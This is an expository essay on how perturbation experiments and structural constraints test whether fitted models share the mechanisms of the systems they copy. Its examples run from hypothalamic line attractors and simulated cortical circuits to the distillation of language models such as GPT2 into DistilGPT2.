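In *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) analysed recordings from the ventromedial hypothalamus of male mice. Stimulating this small region can trigger attacks, but few of its neurons respond specifically to attacking. The researchers fitted a model that switches between several linear rules, using the fewest hidden variables that captured 90 per cent of the variance, usually seven. One variable had a time constant of more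 than 100 seconds. It was low while a mouse sniffed an intruder, higher while it mounted the intruder to show dominance, and highest during attacks. Across 14 mice, those with a longer time constant tended to spend more time attacking (r² = 0.77).

All the line attractor scores were above zero, but that is a weak test, because the longest time constant can't be shorter than the second-longest and so the score can't be negative. The same analysis gave scores close to zero in a neighbouring region, the medial preoptic area, so the method doesn't find line attractors everywhere. But activity there was fast, and the error that Qian and colleagues describe arises when activity is slow, so the comparison shows that the two regions differ but not that the slow one works by feedback.

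*Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* reanalyzes one of these recordings, which has 104 neurons, using a model that also estimates the uncertainty of its fit. The line attractor appeared again, with only two hidden variables. That agreement adds little, because a model with two hidden variables can hardly produce a slow signal without feedback.

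Nair and colleagues wrote that a definitive test would require perturbing the neurons, and Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) carried one out in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. Mice with their heads held still cannot fight, but the same region also becomes active when a mouse watches others fight. The researchers fitted the model to neural activity from a mouse watching a fight, removed the other animals, and used patterned laser light to activate five chosen neurons at a time.

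Each two-second pulse to the neurons that contributed most to the slow variable raised activity further, and much of the increase remained 20 seconds later. Activity stopped building up after the third pulse. When neurons that contributed to a faster variable were stimulated, activity returned to its starting level between pulses. Stimulating neurons in neither group changed neither variable. The model, fitted to data recorded without stimulation, had predicted the difference between the slow and fast groups.

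The laser experiment is far better evidence than a good fit. Lasting activity followed the laser pulses when there was no fight to watch, which shows that the region doesn't merely copy a slow signal from elsewhere. Slow neurons that the laser did not target also accumulated activity, even when the researchers excluded cells within 50 micrometres of a target, so the memory is probably not confined to individual cells.

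The results do less to distinguish a line attractor from a chain. Vinograd and colleagues stress that after they stimulated the fast neurons, the population returned to its earlier point on the line. But this stimulation had little or no effect on the slow neurons, so the same return would occur in any circuit where the two groups barely interact and the fast activity fades.

They also stimulated single slow neurons. In about 36 per cent of the slow pairs tested, the stimulated neuron influenced the other more strongly than any slow neuron influenced a fast one. A strictly one-way network could reach 50 per cent, because one neuron in each pair can influence the other but not the reverse. Mice with stronger influences had longer time constants (r² = 0.87 in eight mice), as expected with feedback. But in the two-neuron chain the apparent time constant is (1 + w²/2)τ, so it also increases with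 connection strength.

The slow connections proposed for this circuit make a chain harder to dismiss. In Vinograd and colleagues' simulations, connections that acted over about 20 seconds, perhaps through slow chemical signals called neuropeptides, could produce the observed persistence, but connections as fast as ordinary excitatory synapses could not. A chain of only five such slow stages could hold a signal for around 100 seconds. Stimulating each neuron in many pairs would be a good way to distinguish a chain from a symmetric line attractor. Influence should be about equal in both directions in a symmetric line attractor and mostly one-way in a chain.

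In a companion study, *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, Mengyu Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024) used light to briefly inhibit the region in freely moving female mice. They did this at different points along a line attractor that they had found by fitting a model. Each time, activity left the line and then returned to the nearest fixed point. A model fitted without data from the inhibition or the 20 seconds after it predicted this return. This is a harder test of the model than stimulating the fast neurons alone, because the light suppressed the network broadly rather than one group of cells.

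Caltech's *Decoding the Hidden Signals of Aggression and Arousal in the Brain* presents the aggression signal simply as a line attractor. The researchers were more careful in *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus* (Nair, Vinograd and colleagues, 2025), where they write that approximate line attractors may encode the intensity and duration of affective internal states, and that the perturbation experiments raise new questions about how circuits and cells produce them. That caution seems right, because the slow, locally sustained activity is well established, but the feedback thought to sustain it is likely but not yet proven.

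### Choosing what to stimulate

Qian and colleagues do not settle how precisely an experimenter must target stimulation to distinguish a line attractor from a chain. The target matters in the two-neuron chain because stimulating neuron 1 shows only that it doesn't sustain its own activity. The experimenter must stimulate neuron 2 to find out where neuron 1's activity comes from.

Müller and colleagues studied how to choose stimulation targets in simulations of 100 neurons whose activity followed three hidden variables in a chain. They kept the eigenvalues fixed and varied how non-normal the chain was. On the most non-normal chain, two existing methods that choose each stimulation from the responses so far needed 116 and 313 stimulations to match the accuracy of 1,000 random ones, while a new method needed 19. The new method repeatedly estimates which input patterns drive each hidden variable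 and divides the stimulation evenly among them, even when those patterns are very similar. The main results assume that the experimenter can record and stimulate every neuron, but in the problem Qian and colleagues describe, the most informative neuron may be one that nobody has found.

### Hidden states without their dynamics

If unrecorded variables cause the trouble, recovering them from the data might seem to cure it. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, tested this on a single neuron. In Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, an electrode can measure the voltage and the current but not the gating variables, which are m and h for sodium and a third, n, for potassium. Each gating variable x moves towards a target that depends on the voltage:

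dx/dt = (x∞(V) − x)/τₓ(V)

Zang and colleagues simulated 2,600 current-clamp and voltage-clamp experiments. In current clamp, the experimenter sets the current and measures the voltage, and in voltage clamp it is the other way round. They trained models to predict the next 20 milliseconds from the previous 15. Their main model had a few hidden variables that relax at voltage-dependent rates, but they gave it no information about the true gates during training or selection.

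Afterwards they fitted a map from the model's hidden variables and the voltage to the true gates. They tested whether the map gave the right value of each gate, and whether that value, as the model ran, changed at the rate that Hodgkin and Huxley's equations require. They scored both by R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for always guessing the average. The results for m, the fastest gate, come from the same 39,616 moments in voltage clamp.

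| Hidden variables in the model | R² for the value of m | R² for its rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.994 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.994 | 0.11 |

The high scores for the value are less impressive than they look, because the imposed voltage alone scored 0.976. In current clamp, with three hidden variables, a map scored 0.89 when it used the measured voltage and 0.41 when it used the voltage the model predicted.

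Part of the gap in the table follows from the equation for the gates. If the decoded value is off by e, the required rate is off by e/τₓ, where τₓ is the gate's time constant. An error of 0.01 changes the rate by 0.002 per millisecond in a gate with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, but by 0.05 per millisecond in a gate with a time constant of 0.2 milliseconds. A second error arises when the decoded gate doesn't follow the equation even at its decoded value. The two errors can cancel or add up, so models with nearly identical scores for the value can have very different errors in the rate.

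The map could also cause a low score for the rate, since a curve can pass close to every point and still have the wrong slope. Zang and colleagues tried larger and more flexible maps, and the gap remained. They also applied the whole procedure to the true equations written in disguised coordinates, where it gave 0.995 and 0.970, so it can detect the right dynamics when they are present. They limit their conclusion to the models and maps they tested.

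Interventions also mattered in a comparison by Zang and colleagues. They trained two versions of a method that searches for equations, and gave only one of them the experimenter's commands as an input. Both recovered the gates about equally well in new kinds of experiment, with an R² of 0.74. But in voltage clamp, the version with the commands scored 0.63 on how its hidden variables changed, while the version without them scored −0.12, which is worse than always guessing the average.

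## Two simulated circuits with the same activity and different wiring

Recording every neuron would prevent the false attractors that come from partial recording, but it might still not reveal how a circuit works. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026) built two simulated circuits. Corresponding neurons had almost identical average activity, but only one circuit contained feedback. They fitted networks to recordings of every neuron, then tested whether these networks could predict an intervention absent from the training data. The kind of network that fitted the recordings best was among the worst at predicting the intervention.

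### Two areas that are always active together

Suppose that two brain areas, A and B, are either both active or both silent on every trial. One explanation is feedforward: an outside input activates A on half of the trials, and A always activates B. The other involves feedback: each area has its own outside input, which arrives with probability p, and each area always activates the other. Both areas are then active unless neither input arrives, so they are active with probability

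1 − (1 − p)²

If p is about 0.29, this equals 0.5, and the two explanations make the same predictions. Someone who records only whether each area is active cannot tell them apart, however many trials they collect.

Silencing B separates them at once. In the feedforward case, A is still active on 50 per cent of trials. In the feedback case, A loses the trials on which only B's input arrived, and is active on 29 per cent. (Silencing A would separate them too, but only because B has an outside input in one case and not in the other.)

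Sourmpis and colleagues turned this puzzle into two circuits of 500 spiking neurons, with 250 neurons in each area, four fifths of them excitatory. A spiking neuron sends brief pulses instead of holding a smoothly varying activity. Its voltage v changes from one time step to the next according to

vₜ = αvₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)uₜ − θzₜ₋₁ + noise

where u is the neuron's input, α sets how slowly the voltage leaks away, and z is 1 if the neuron has just fired and 0 otherwise. The neuron becomes more likely to fire as v approaches the threshold θ, and firing lowers v by θ.

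Only the second circuit has connections from area B to area A. Sourmpis and colleagues trained both circuits to match the same average time course for each neuron and the same distribution of population responses across trials. In both circuits, a stimulus triggers a short burst on about half of the trials (hits), starting after 4 milliseconds in A and 12 milliseconds in B. On the other trials (misses), both areas stay at their resting level.

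Unlike the data in the puzzle with two areas, these recordings contain the time of every spike, so some trace of the feedback probably remains. For example, a spike in one neuron of B might make a spike in a particular neuron of A slightly more likely. But such traces are faint, and averaging over trials or over a whole population removes most of them.

### A generic network and a constrained one

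Sourmpis and colleagues recorded 2,000 trials from each circuit and used half for fitting and half for testing. They fitted two main kinds of network, both with 500 units, one for each recorded neuron.

The generic network is a kind that researchers often fit to neural data. Its units have smooth, S-shaped responses, and any unit can excite or inhibit any other. The constrained network has spiking units and obeys Dale's law, so each unit either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. Its inhibitory units connect only within their own area, as inhibitory neurons mostly do in the cortex. Training also penalises connections between areas, so few remain. Neither network starts with information about whether B sends feedback to A.

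Both networks minimise the same errors. One error is the gap between each unit's average time course and that of its neuron. On its own, this would be a poor guide, because a network that gave a half-sized response on every trial would have the same average as one that responded fully on half of them. A second error therefore compares single trials:

L = min Σₖ Σₜ ‖Tₖ(t) − T̂π₍ₖ₎(t)‖²

Here Tₖ(t) is the average activity of each area at time t in simulated trial k, and T̂ is the same average for the recorded trials. The minimum is over all pairings π of simulated trials with recorded ones, so hits pair with hits and misses with misses. A third term penalises large weights.

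Training adjusted only the recurrent weights of the fitted networks. The remaining parameters came directly from the reference circuits, an advantage nobody has when fitting a network to a brain.

### Predicting the effect of light

In an optogenetic experiment, researchers give chosen neurons light-sensitive channels so that they can control those neurons with light. To silence an area of cortex, they usually activate its inhibitory neurons, which suppress the rest. Sourmpis and colleagues imitated this by injecting current into B's inhibitory neurons for 40 milliseconds around the stimulus. They also activated B by injecting current into its excitatory neurons. They repeated both manipulations in the fitted networks, without retraining them, and used the single-trial error to compare activity in A.

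| Fitted network | Feedforward circuit, no light | Feedforward circuit, light | Feedback circuit, no light | Feedback circuit, light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.16 | 1.15 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| Constrained | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Constrained, without Dale's law | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 2.21 |
| Constrained, without local inhibition | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 1.19 |
| Constrained, without the sparsity penalty | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
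| Constrained, without spikes | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Constrained, without the single-trial error | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

Without light, the generic network fits slightly better than the constrained one in both circuits. With light, its error is more than four times the constrained network's. The individual figures are uncertain because Sourmpis and colleagues trained only three to six networks of each kind. For example, the 95 per cent interval around 1.15 is ±1.07. But averaged over both circuits, the error under light is 1.19 for the generic network and 0.26 for the constrained one, and this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0003).

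The networks also differed in how often they predicted a hit. For this comparison, Sourmpis and colleagues counted a trial as a hit if A's average firing rate exceeded 8 spikes per second. They left B out of the definition because the light changes its activity directly. The generic network mispredicted the light's effect on the hit rate by an average of 48.5 percentage points, and the constrained network by 7. When the researchers silenced B, every trial in the generic network became a hit.

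Dale's law and local inhibition accounted for most of the improvement. Spikes made no significant difference (p = 0.31). The sparsity penalty also made no significant difference overall, although removing it seems to have hurt in the feedforward circuit. That would make sense, because penalizing connections between areas pushes the fit towards no feedback, which is correct for that circuit. However, the estimate was 1.37 ± 1.42, so this could be chance.

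### Why the signs matter

A network can fit the recordings and still respond to light in the wrong way. Suppose, for example, that B does send feedback, and that a unit in A should receive an input of 1 from B on hits and 0 on misses. B contains one excitatory and one inhibitory neuron, both with an activity of 1 on hits and 0 on misses. Any two weights that add up to 1 then fit the data perfectly. Now light raises the inhibitory neuron's activity to 3, and this neuron silences the excitatory one.

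| Constraints on the fit | Possible weights from the excitatory and inhibitory neurons | Input to A on hits | Input to A under light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Dale's law | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Dale's law and local inhibition | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without constraints, the fitted model makes the inhibitory neuron excitatory, because the two neurons are active at the same time. Silencing B then excites A. With Dale's law alone, the light suppresses A directly through a connection that doesn't exist in the real circuit. Sourmpis and colleagues saw this error in the networks without local inhibition, where stimulating B's inhibitory neurons lowered A's resting activity. The fit has a single solution only when both constraints apply, and that solution correctly predicts the light's effect on A.

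More trials of the same kind would not help in this example, because the two neurons would still rise and fall together. The constraints supply information that the recordings lack.

### Silencing areas of the mouse cortex

Sourmpis and colleagues then used recordings that Esmaeili and colleagues published in 2021. In half the trials, the experimenters deflected a mouse's whisker. After a one-second delay, a sound signaled that the mouse could lick a spout for water. In the other half, the whisker stayed still, and licking led to a time-out.

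The recordings cover 6,182 neurons or likely neurons in 12 areas of 18 mice. Sourmpis and colleagues chose the six areas most relevant to the task and modelled 250 neurons from each, or 1,500 in total. They identified the inhibitory neurons by the shape of their electrical pulses. Since the model combines neurons from different recording sessions, no single mouse contains the network it represents. The model also produces a simulated jaw movement, which a separate classifier labels as licking or not licking. The classifier was right 94 per cent of the time on real jaw movements.

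The generic network again fitted the unperturbed trials better, with an error of 0.62 against 0.76 for the constrained network. The experimenters had also silenced one area at a time, either around the whisker stimulus, during the delay or while the mouse chose whether to lick. The generic network's predictions of the change in licking were wrong by 21 percentage points on average, and the constrained network's by 16 (p = 0.014). The constrained network predicted the effects well for the first area to process whisker signals and for two motor areas near the end of the pathway, but underestimated them for the other three areas.

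This advantage is smaller than in the simulation and harder to interpret. In the sessions with light that Sourmpis and colleagues used, the experimenters had recorded only behaviour, so the model's neural activity could not be compared with real activity. A network could predict the right number of licks even if silencing one area affected the others in the wrong way. A comparison with a forecast of no change would also help.

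The test also depended partly on the perturbation data, because Sourmpis and colleagues set the strength of the simulated light to bring their model as close as possible to the recorded lick rates. If they chose that strength for the constrained network and then used it for both networks, the choice may have favoured the constrained one.

They did need some such information. García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, explain why with a system that has a single variable x:

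dx = [−(ax³ − cx − d) + bu] dt + noise

The experimenter supplies the input u, and b determines how strongly the system responds to it. If u is zero throughout a recording, b has no effect on the recording. Two systems with b = 1 and b = 2 would behave identically until someone stimulated them. Similarly, recordings without light contain no information about how strongly a given amount of light drives the inhibitory neurons.

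### Training on perturbed trials

If models fail because their training data contain no interventions, the obvious remedy is to include some. A reviewer of the mouse and simulation study suggested this, adding that it might also improve predictions for neurons not perturbed during training. Some of the biological constraints might then be unnecessary.

Sourmpis and colleagues agreed that including perturbed trials would probably improve the predictions, but they left them out for two reasons. Each area had too few trials with light to train and test the networks reliably, and including them would have defeated the purpose of the study, which was to test whether constraints help a network predict a kind of event absent from its training data. They also argued that even a model trained on everything available needs some interventions held back for testing.

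The second reason is sound, but it defends the test and doesn't show that the constraints are necessary. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, provide evidence for the reviewer's view. Their model explains recordings through a few hidden variables x:

xₜ₊₁ = mₜ ⊙ g(xₜ) + Buₜ + noise

The function g describes how the hidden variables change on their own, and B describes which hidden variables each stimulation u affects. The vector m contains a 0 for each variable the experimenter is controlling and a 1 for every other variable, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. During an intervention, the controlled variable therefore no longer depends on its own past or on the other variables.

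Tolle and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, data with such interventions determine everything about the hidden variables except their order, scale and zero point. Without interventions, a change of basis could also mix the variables together. The main condition is that for every pair of hidden variables, some intervention affects exactly one. With three variables, two interventions can be enough if one affects the first and second variables and the other affects the second and third. The first intervention alone could not separate the first two variables.

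In simulations of a system with two stable states, Tolle and colleagues increased the number of interventions in the training data from none to about 600. The accuracy of the recovered hidden variables rose from near chance to nearly perfect. The model's ability to reconstruct the recordings, which researchers more commonly report, was nearly perfect throughout. Its ability to predict a whole trial from the starting state alone was a better measure, because it closely followed the accuracy of the hidden variables. Pulses of varying strength helped much more than repeated identical ones, and irregular timing helped a little.

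Even with perturbed trials, assumptions about the circuit are still necessary. When Tolle and colleagues fitted a linear model to the same system, it merged the two stable states into one, even though the training data included interventions. The theorem also assumes that an intervention completely overrides a variable's past, whereas electrical stimulation may only add to what the neurons are already doing. Tolle and colleagues' tests on real recordings, from a macaque and a person with epilepsy, compare linear with nonlinear models, so they don't show how much the perturbed trials contributed.

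### The right mechanism or the right constraints

Sourmpis and colleagues propose their perturbation test as a measure of whether a fitted network has the right mechanism. The conclusion we can draw when a network passes depends on the intervention used.

The change in hit rate is a weak test for feedback in the simulated circuits. Silencing B changed the hit rate by 0 points in the feedforward circuit and by −3 points in the feedback circuit, a much smaller drop than in the puzzle with two areas. A forecast of no change would have been almost right for both. The constrained network's average error of 7 points shows that it avoided the generic network's absurd predictions, but not that it had detected whether B sends feedback to A.

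The time course of activity in A is more informative. When the researchers activated B, feedback produced an early rise in A, which should be absent from the feedforward circuit. The constrained networks reproduced this difference, and here spikes and the sparsity penalty did seem to help. Sourmpis and colleagues call these results subtle and expect them to be harder to reproduce than the main finding. They also say their method is unsuitable for recovering individual connections. A useful further test would compare each fitted network with both circuits under light. A network that had recovered the wiring should match the circuit it was fitted to better than the other.

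The constraints that helped most were closely related to the intervention. The light acts on one type of cell, and Dale's law and local inhibition specify what those cells do to their targets. Sourmpis and colleagues suggest that this is why these two constraints mattered, and that spikes might matter more for interventions with precise timing. Both reference circuits also obeyed the constraints by design, which favored the constrained network. The mouse data don't have this bias, and there the constrained network's advantage was only five points.

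However, the constraints are facts about causal organisation. A network in which inhibitory neurons inhibit is closer to the cortex than one in which they may excite. So the results are good evidence for a shared mechanism at the level of areas and cell types, at least for interventions that act on whole cell types. They are much weaker evidence about which neurons within an area influence which others. García Alanis and colleagues make a similar point, that a model can correctly predict new perturbations without identifying the biology behind them. Dhawan's interventions on the fly models showed that this problem remains even when the wiring is known.

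Stimulating a few neurons at a time would test the finer level. Sourmpis and colleagues show how a fitted network could choose them. If Y is the total jaw movement and uᵢ the input to neuron i, a small stimulation Δuᵢ changes the movement by approximately

ΔY ≈ Σᵢ (dY/duᵢ) Δuᵢ

The derivatives are easy to calculate in a fitted network but slow to measure in an animal. In simulations where a constrained network fitted to the mouse data stood in for the mouse, stimulating the 20 neurons with the largest positive derivatives increased the movement, and stimulating those with the most negative derivatives reduced it. A real mouse would be a much harder test, because the derivatives would depend on whether the fit had found the right neurons.

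### A simulated zebrafish

Sourmpis and colleagues specified which neurons in their networks excite and which inhibit, and used training to find most of the connections. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) did roughly the opposite, specifying which neurons were connected but not the signs or strengths of the connections.

Their reference network controls a simulated zebrafish larva that watches moving stripes and swims or turns to follow them. It has 36 units. Eight of them, in the early pretectum, receive motion signals from the eyes. They drive 24 units in the late pretectum, which combine signals from both eyes and in turn drive four command units for swimming and turning. The activity h of an early unit follows its sensory signal s with a delay:

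hₜ = (1 − α)hₜ₋₁ + αsₜ

The late units have no memory. Their activity depends only on what the early units are doing at that moment.

The researchers recorded all 36 units under four combinations of movement in front of the two eyes, for a total of 400,000 one-millisecond time steps. They used three combinations for training, validation and testing, and kept the fourth to test the models on a new stimulus. Each model predicted the next 256 steps, and its score was the average absolute error, with activity scaled from 0 to 1.

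Lueckmann and colleagues first gave the true model of the circuit only the past activity, with the sensory signal set to zero. The model predicted worse than the simplest baseline, which repeats the last observed value. In the equation for the early units, α is 0.01 while the fish rests, so without sensory input only 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8 per cent, of an early unit's activity is left after 256 steps. In the simulation, the stripes keep moving and activity stays up, so repeating the last value predicts better. Anyone who chose between these models by prediction error would have rejected the correct mechanism. With the sensory signal included, the true model's error fell to the limit of the computer's numerical precision.

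The other four baselines were standard forecasting methods. NLinear, TiDE and TSMixer map recent activity directly to the whole prediction, while DeepAR is a recurrent network that predicts one step at a time. Adding the sensory signal helped TSMixer and DeepAR but not TiDE, which applies the same rule to every unit and so cannot represent a stimulus that affects units differently.

Lueckmann and colleagues then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to search for better models. It repeatedly rewrote short programs that predict the next step, and the search favoured programs with low error on the validation data. One search of up to 500 programs had no anatomical information. The other received a table showing which early units connect to which late units, and a description of the circuit's organisation.

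| Best program from each search | Without anatomy | With anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, familiar stimuli | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Prediction error, new stimulus | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
| Error in effective connectivity | 8.33 | 0.26 |
| Error in recovery from a disturbance, at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Error in recovery from a disturbance, while swimming | 0.29 | 0.04 |

Both programs predicted familiar stimuli almost perfectly, and the one without anatomy beat the standard forecasting baselines by nearly a factor of ten. But its error on the new stimulus was about 500 times that of the program with anatomy. This program was unusually bad on the new stimulus. Among the 50 best programs from each search, the median error on that stimulus was 0.00833 without anatomy and 0.00030 with it, a ratio of about 28.

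Effective connectivity measures how much a small change in one unit affects each of the others one step later. In the program without anatomy, late units influenced one another, although the true circuit has no connections between them. This error is easy to make because a late unit's activity barely changes in a millisecond, so the late units' previous activity predicts it very well without the early units that cause it. These predictions are accurate as long as the stimuli are familiar.

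The program with anatomy could not make this mistake, because its instructions specified that late units do not depend on their own past. They also specified which visual signal drives each early unit and that swimming changes how the early units update. Part of the program's success therefore came from information the researchers supplied. But the instructions did not include the sign (excitatory or inhibitory) or strength of each connection, and the program recovered the pattern of both. This is evidence that a wiring diagram without signs can be enough to find a mechanism, at least when the recordings include every unit and the sensory signals.

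For real recordings, Lueckmann and colleagues recommend using the activity of sensory neurons to predict the activity of the neurons they drive. They also recommend judging models mainly on new types of stimulus or on perturbations. Their own test had no measurement noise or missing units, and they leave noisy and partial recordings to future work.

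## Language models trained to copy another model

It is hard to establish whether a language model trained to reproduce another works in the same way as the original, even though researchers can read and change any unit in either model. Neuroscientists don't have this access, because there are neurons that nobody can record or stimulate. Language model researchers also have plenty of pairs to compare, since engineers routinely train one model to reproduce another.

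Engineers call this kind of training distillation. The reference network is the teacher, and the fitted network is the student. The student is usually smaller and takes less compute to run.

### What each training signal fixes

A language model gives every possible next word a score z, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T is normally 1. If three words have scores of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Raising T to 4 changes these to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so the teacher's preferences among the less likely words count for more. In basic distillation, the student minimises the gap between its probabilities and the teacher's on the same text, often at a raised temperature. Other versions also train the student to match something inside the teacher.

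| The student matches | Fixed, on the training texts | Left free |
|---|---|---|
| the teacher's probabilities | the output | all internal activity |
| the direction of activity in one layer (cosine similarity) | that layer's activity, apart from its size | how earlier layers produce it |
| the geometry of activity in chosen components (CKA) | which texts evoke similar activity there | which units carry it, and its effect on the output |
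| the teacher's output after a swap of internal states | the effect of the swapped state on the output | how the units within that state are arranged |

*Circuit Distillation* (2025) uses the CKA signal to train a student to match selected circuits of the teacher, where a circuit is a set of components that together perform a task. Its stated goal is to transfer particular abilities, not to prove the two models strictly equivalent. That goal is sensible because two components can have the same geometry but affect the output differently.

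Training a student to copy the reasoning a teacher writes before its answer, as well as the answer itself, does not solve the problem either. The student may read its answer off the reasoning, or it may work out the answer directly from the question and write the reasoning without using it. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) points out that a model of the second kind can always reproduce the statistics of the first exactly. An intervention distinguishes the two. If someone changes "3 × 4 = 12" to "3 × 4 = 13" in the student's reasoning, only a student that uses the reasoning will change its answer.

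### How closely students match their teachers

Students often fail to match even the teacher's outputs. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) studied this, mostly with image networks, in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* In their most informative experiments, the student had the same architecture as the teacher, so the teacher's own weights would have made it a perfect copy.

A small network trained to copy its teacher at reading handwritten digits gave the same answer as the teacher on more than 99 per cent of test images. But when a larger network, ResNet-56, learned to sort photographs into 100 classes, student and teacher agreed on fewer than 80 per cent of test images, even with many extra training images. Some students were more accurate than their teachers, so they could not have been perfect copies.

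Agreement alone is a poor measure of whether one network has copied another, because two networks that are right on 75 and 95 per cent of images must agree on at least 70 per cent of them. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained other students on a different teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did, which means that much of the agreement came from both networks being right.

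Training was the main obstacle. In a simplified experiment with a smaller network, ResNet-20, the student agreed with its teacher on only 79 per cent of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83 per cent after 5,000. Other students started from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. With 25 per cent of the teacher's weights in the mixture, training still got stuck, but with 37.5 per cent, agreement rose to nearly 100 per cent. The poor copies were therefore due to a limit of the training procedure, and we can't infer from them that the student was unable to use the teacher's mechanism.

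Stanton and colleagues also started some students from the same random weights as their teacher. In the first stage of the network, the average CKA between teacher and student was 0.95 for these students and 0.94 for the others. Agreement with the teacher on test images was 77 per cent for both groups, so the slightly closer activity, if the difference was real, did not bring the outputs closer.

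*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that students never agreed with their teachers 100 per cent of the time, although those that agreed more also gained more from distillation. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak link between a student's performance and how closely its reasoning resembled the teacher's. The two results are hard to compare because the first paper counts identical answers and the second scores the similarity of whole passages of text.

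### What a smaller language model keeps

*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compares the inner workings of GPT2, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, with those of its student DistilGPT2, which has 6 layers and 82 million parameters. Both models are very small by current standards, which made it possible to trace a whole circuit. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and one MLP, a block of units that processes each position separately.

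The task was to continue a sequence of numbers scattered through text such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." Haskins and Adams scored each model by the logit of the correct next number minus the logit of the last number given. They ablated components one at a time, replacing each component's activity with its average over prompts whose numbers were scrambled. They counted a component as part of the circuit if ablating it lowered the score by at least 20 per cent.

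| Job of the attention head | Change in GPT2's score when ablated | Change in DistilGPT2's score when ablated |
|---|---|---|
| detects repeated items | −28% | no such head |
| detects the numbers | −33% | −88% |
| moves the numbers to the end of the text | −42% | −73% |
| attends to the last number, to find its successor | −35% | −78% |

The student kept three of these four jobs and dropped one. It also seems to have merged two MLPs from neighbouring layers of GPT2 that help compute the next number. A single MLP in DistilGPT2 resembles both, with similarities of 0.63 and 0.69. Another of GPT2's MLPs, which pushes the answer towards repeating the last number, has no counterpart in the student. Its absence probably helps the student, since ablating it raised GPT2's score.

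The two models appear to use much the same algorithm. Both find the numbers, bring them to the end of the text and work out the next number. They differ in how much they depend on single heads, and Haskins and Adams conclude that the student is less robust because it lacks backups.

The percentages exaggerate this difference, because GPT2 starts from a score of 6.12 and DistilGPT2 from 3.75. In absolute terms, ablating the head that moves the numbers lowers GPT2's score by about 2.5 and DistilGPT2's by about 2.7. The gap is larger for the other two jobs (2.0 against 3.3, and 2.1 against 2.9). Ablating all the heads that share a job at once would be a fairer test of whether that job matters equally in both models.

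Haskins and Adams found the same pattern in two other pairs: BERT and DistilBERT, and the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 and its four-billion-parameter student Minitron. In all three pairs, ablating a component hurt the student more on average. DistilGPT2 has half as many components as GPT2, which explains some of the difference between them, since spreading the same total effect over half as many components would double the average. But DistilGPT2's average was four times GPT2's, so having fewer components is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

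A student can also inherit its organisation from the teacher's weights instead of learning it from the teacher's outputs. Engineers made Minitron by removing layers from Llama and then training what remained on Llama's outputs. Similar heads in the two models are therefore weak evidence that copying outputs transfers a mechanism. A student that started from random weights would be a better test.

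Tracing circuits by hand is slow, so Haskins and Adams propose a score for the whole comparison. Each of the teacher's n components is paired with the most similar component in the student, and

A = (1/n) Σ S (1 − |I_T − I_S|)

where S is the similarity of the pair's activity, and I_T and I_S are the effects of ablating each component, divided by the largest effect in its own model. The score falls when the researchers add noise to the student's activity, as it should.

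GPT2 and DistilGPT2 have a similarity score of 0.92 on a task that only GPT2 can do. The task is to work out who receives something. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and stops just before saying who John gives the milk to, the next word should be "Mary". On average, GPT2 scores the right name 3.26 higher than the wrong one, while DistilGPT2 scores it 0.29 lower. The similarity score can still be high because the formula counts every component equally, so two components with similar activity raise it even if neither has any effect in its model. Dividing by the largest effect also hides whether the student's most important head has much effect. A high score may therefore mean that the models have similar parts, even if the student's parts don't work together.

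### Swapping internal states

An interchange intervention compares what the parts of two networks do. It takes four steps:

1. Run the first network on one input, the source, and save the state of some internal part.
2. Run it on another input, the base, and replace that part's state with the saved one.
3. Let the rest of the network finish, and record the output.
4. Do the same in the second network, using the same two inputs and the corresponding part, and compare the outputs.

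Suppose two networks add three numbers. One computes a + b and then adds c, while the other computes b + c and then adds a, so their answers are always the same. Take 1, 2, 3 as the base input and 4, 5, 7 as the source input. If we replace the intermediate sum in the base run with the one from the source run, the first network returns 9 + 3 = 12 and the second returns 1 + 12 = 13. These outputs match neither the base total of 6 nor the source total of 16, and they show which two numbers each network added first.

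A simple model is a causal abstraction of a complex one if every intervention on the simple model has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the complex one. Causal abstraction is a strict form of sharing a causal organisation at a stated level.

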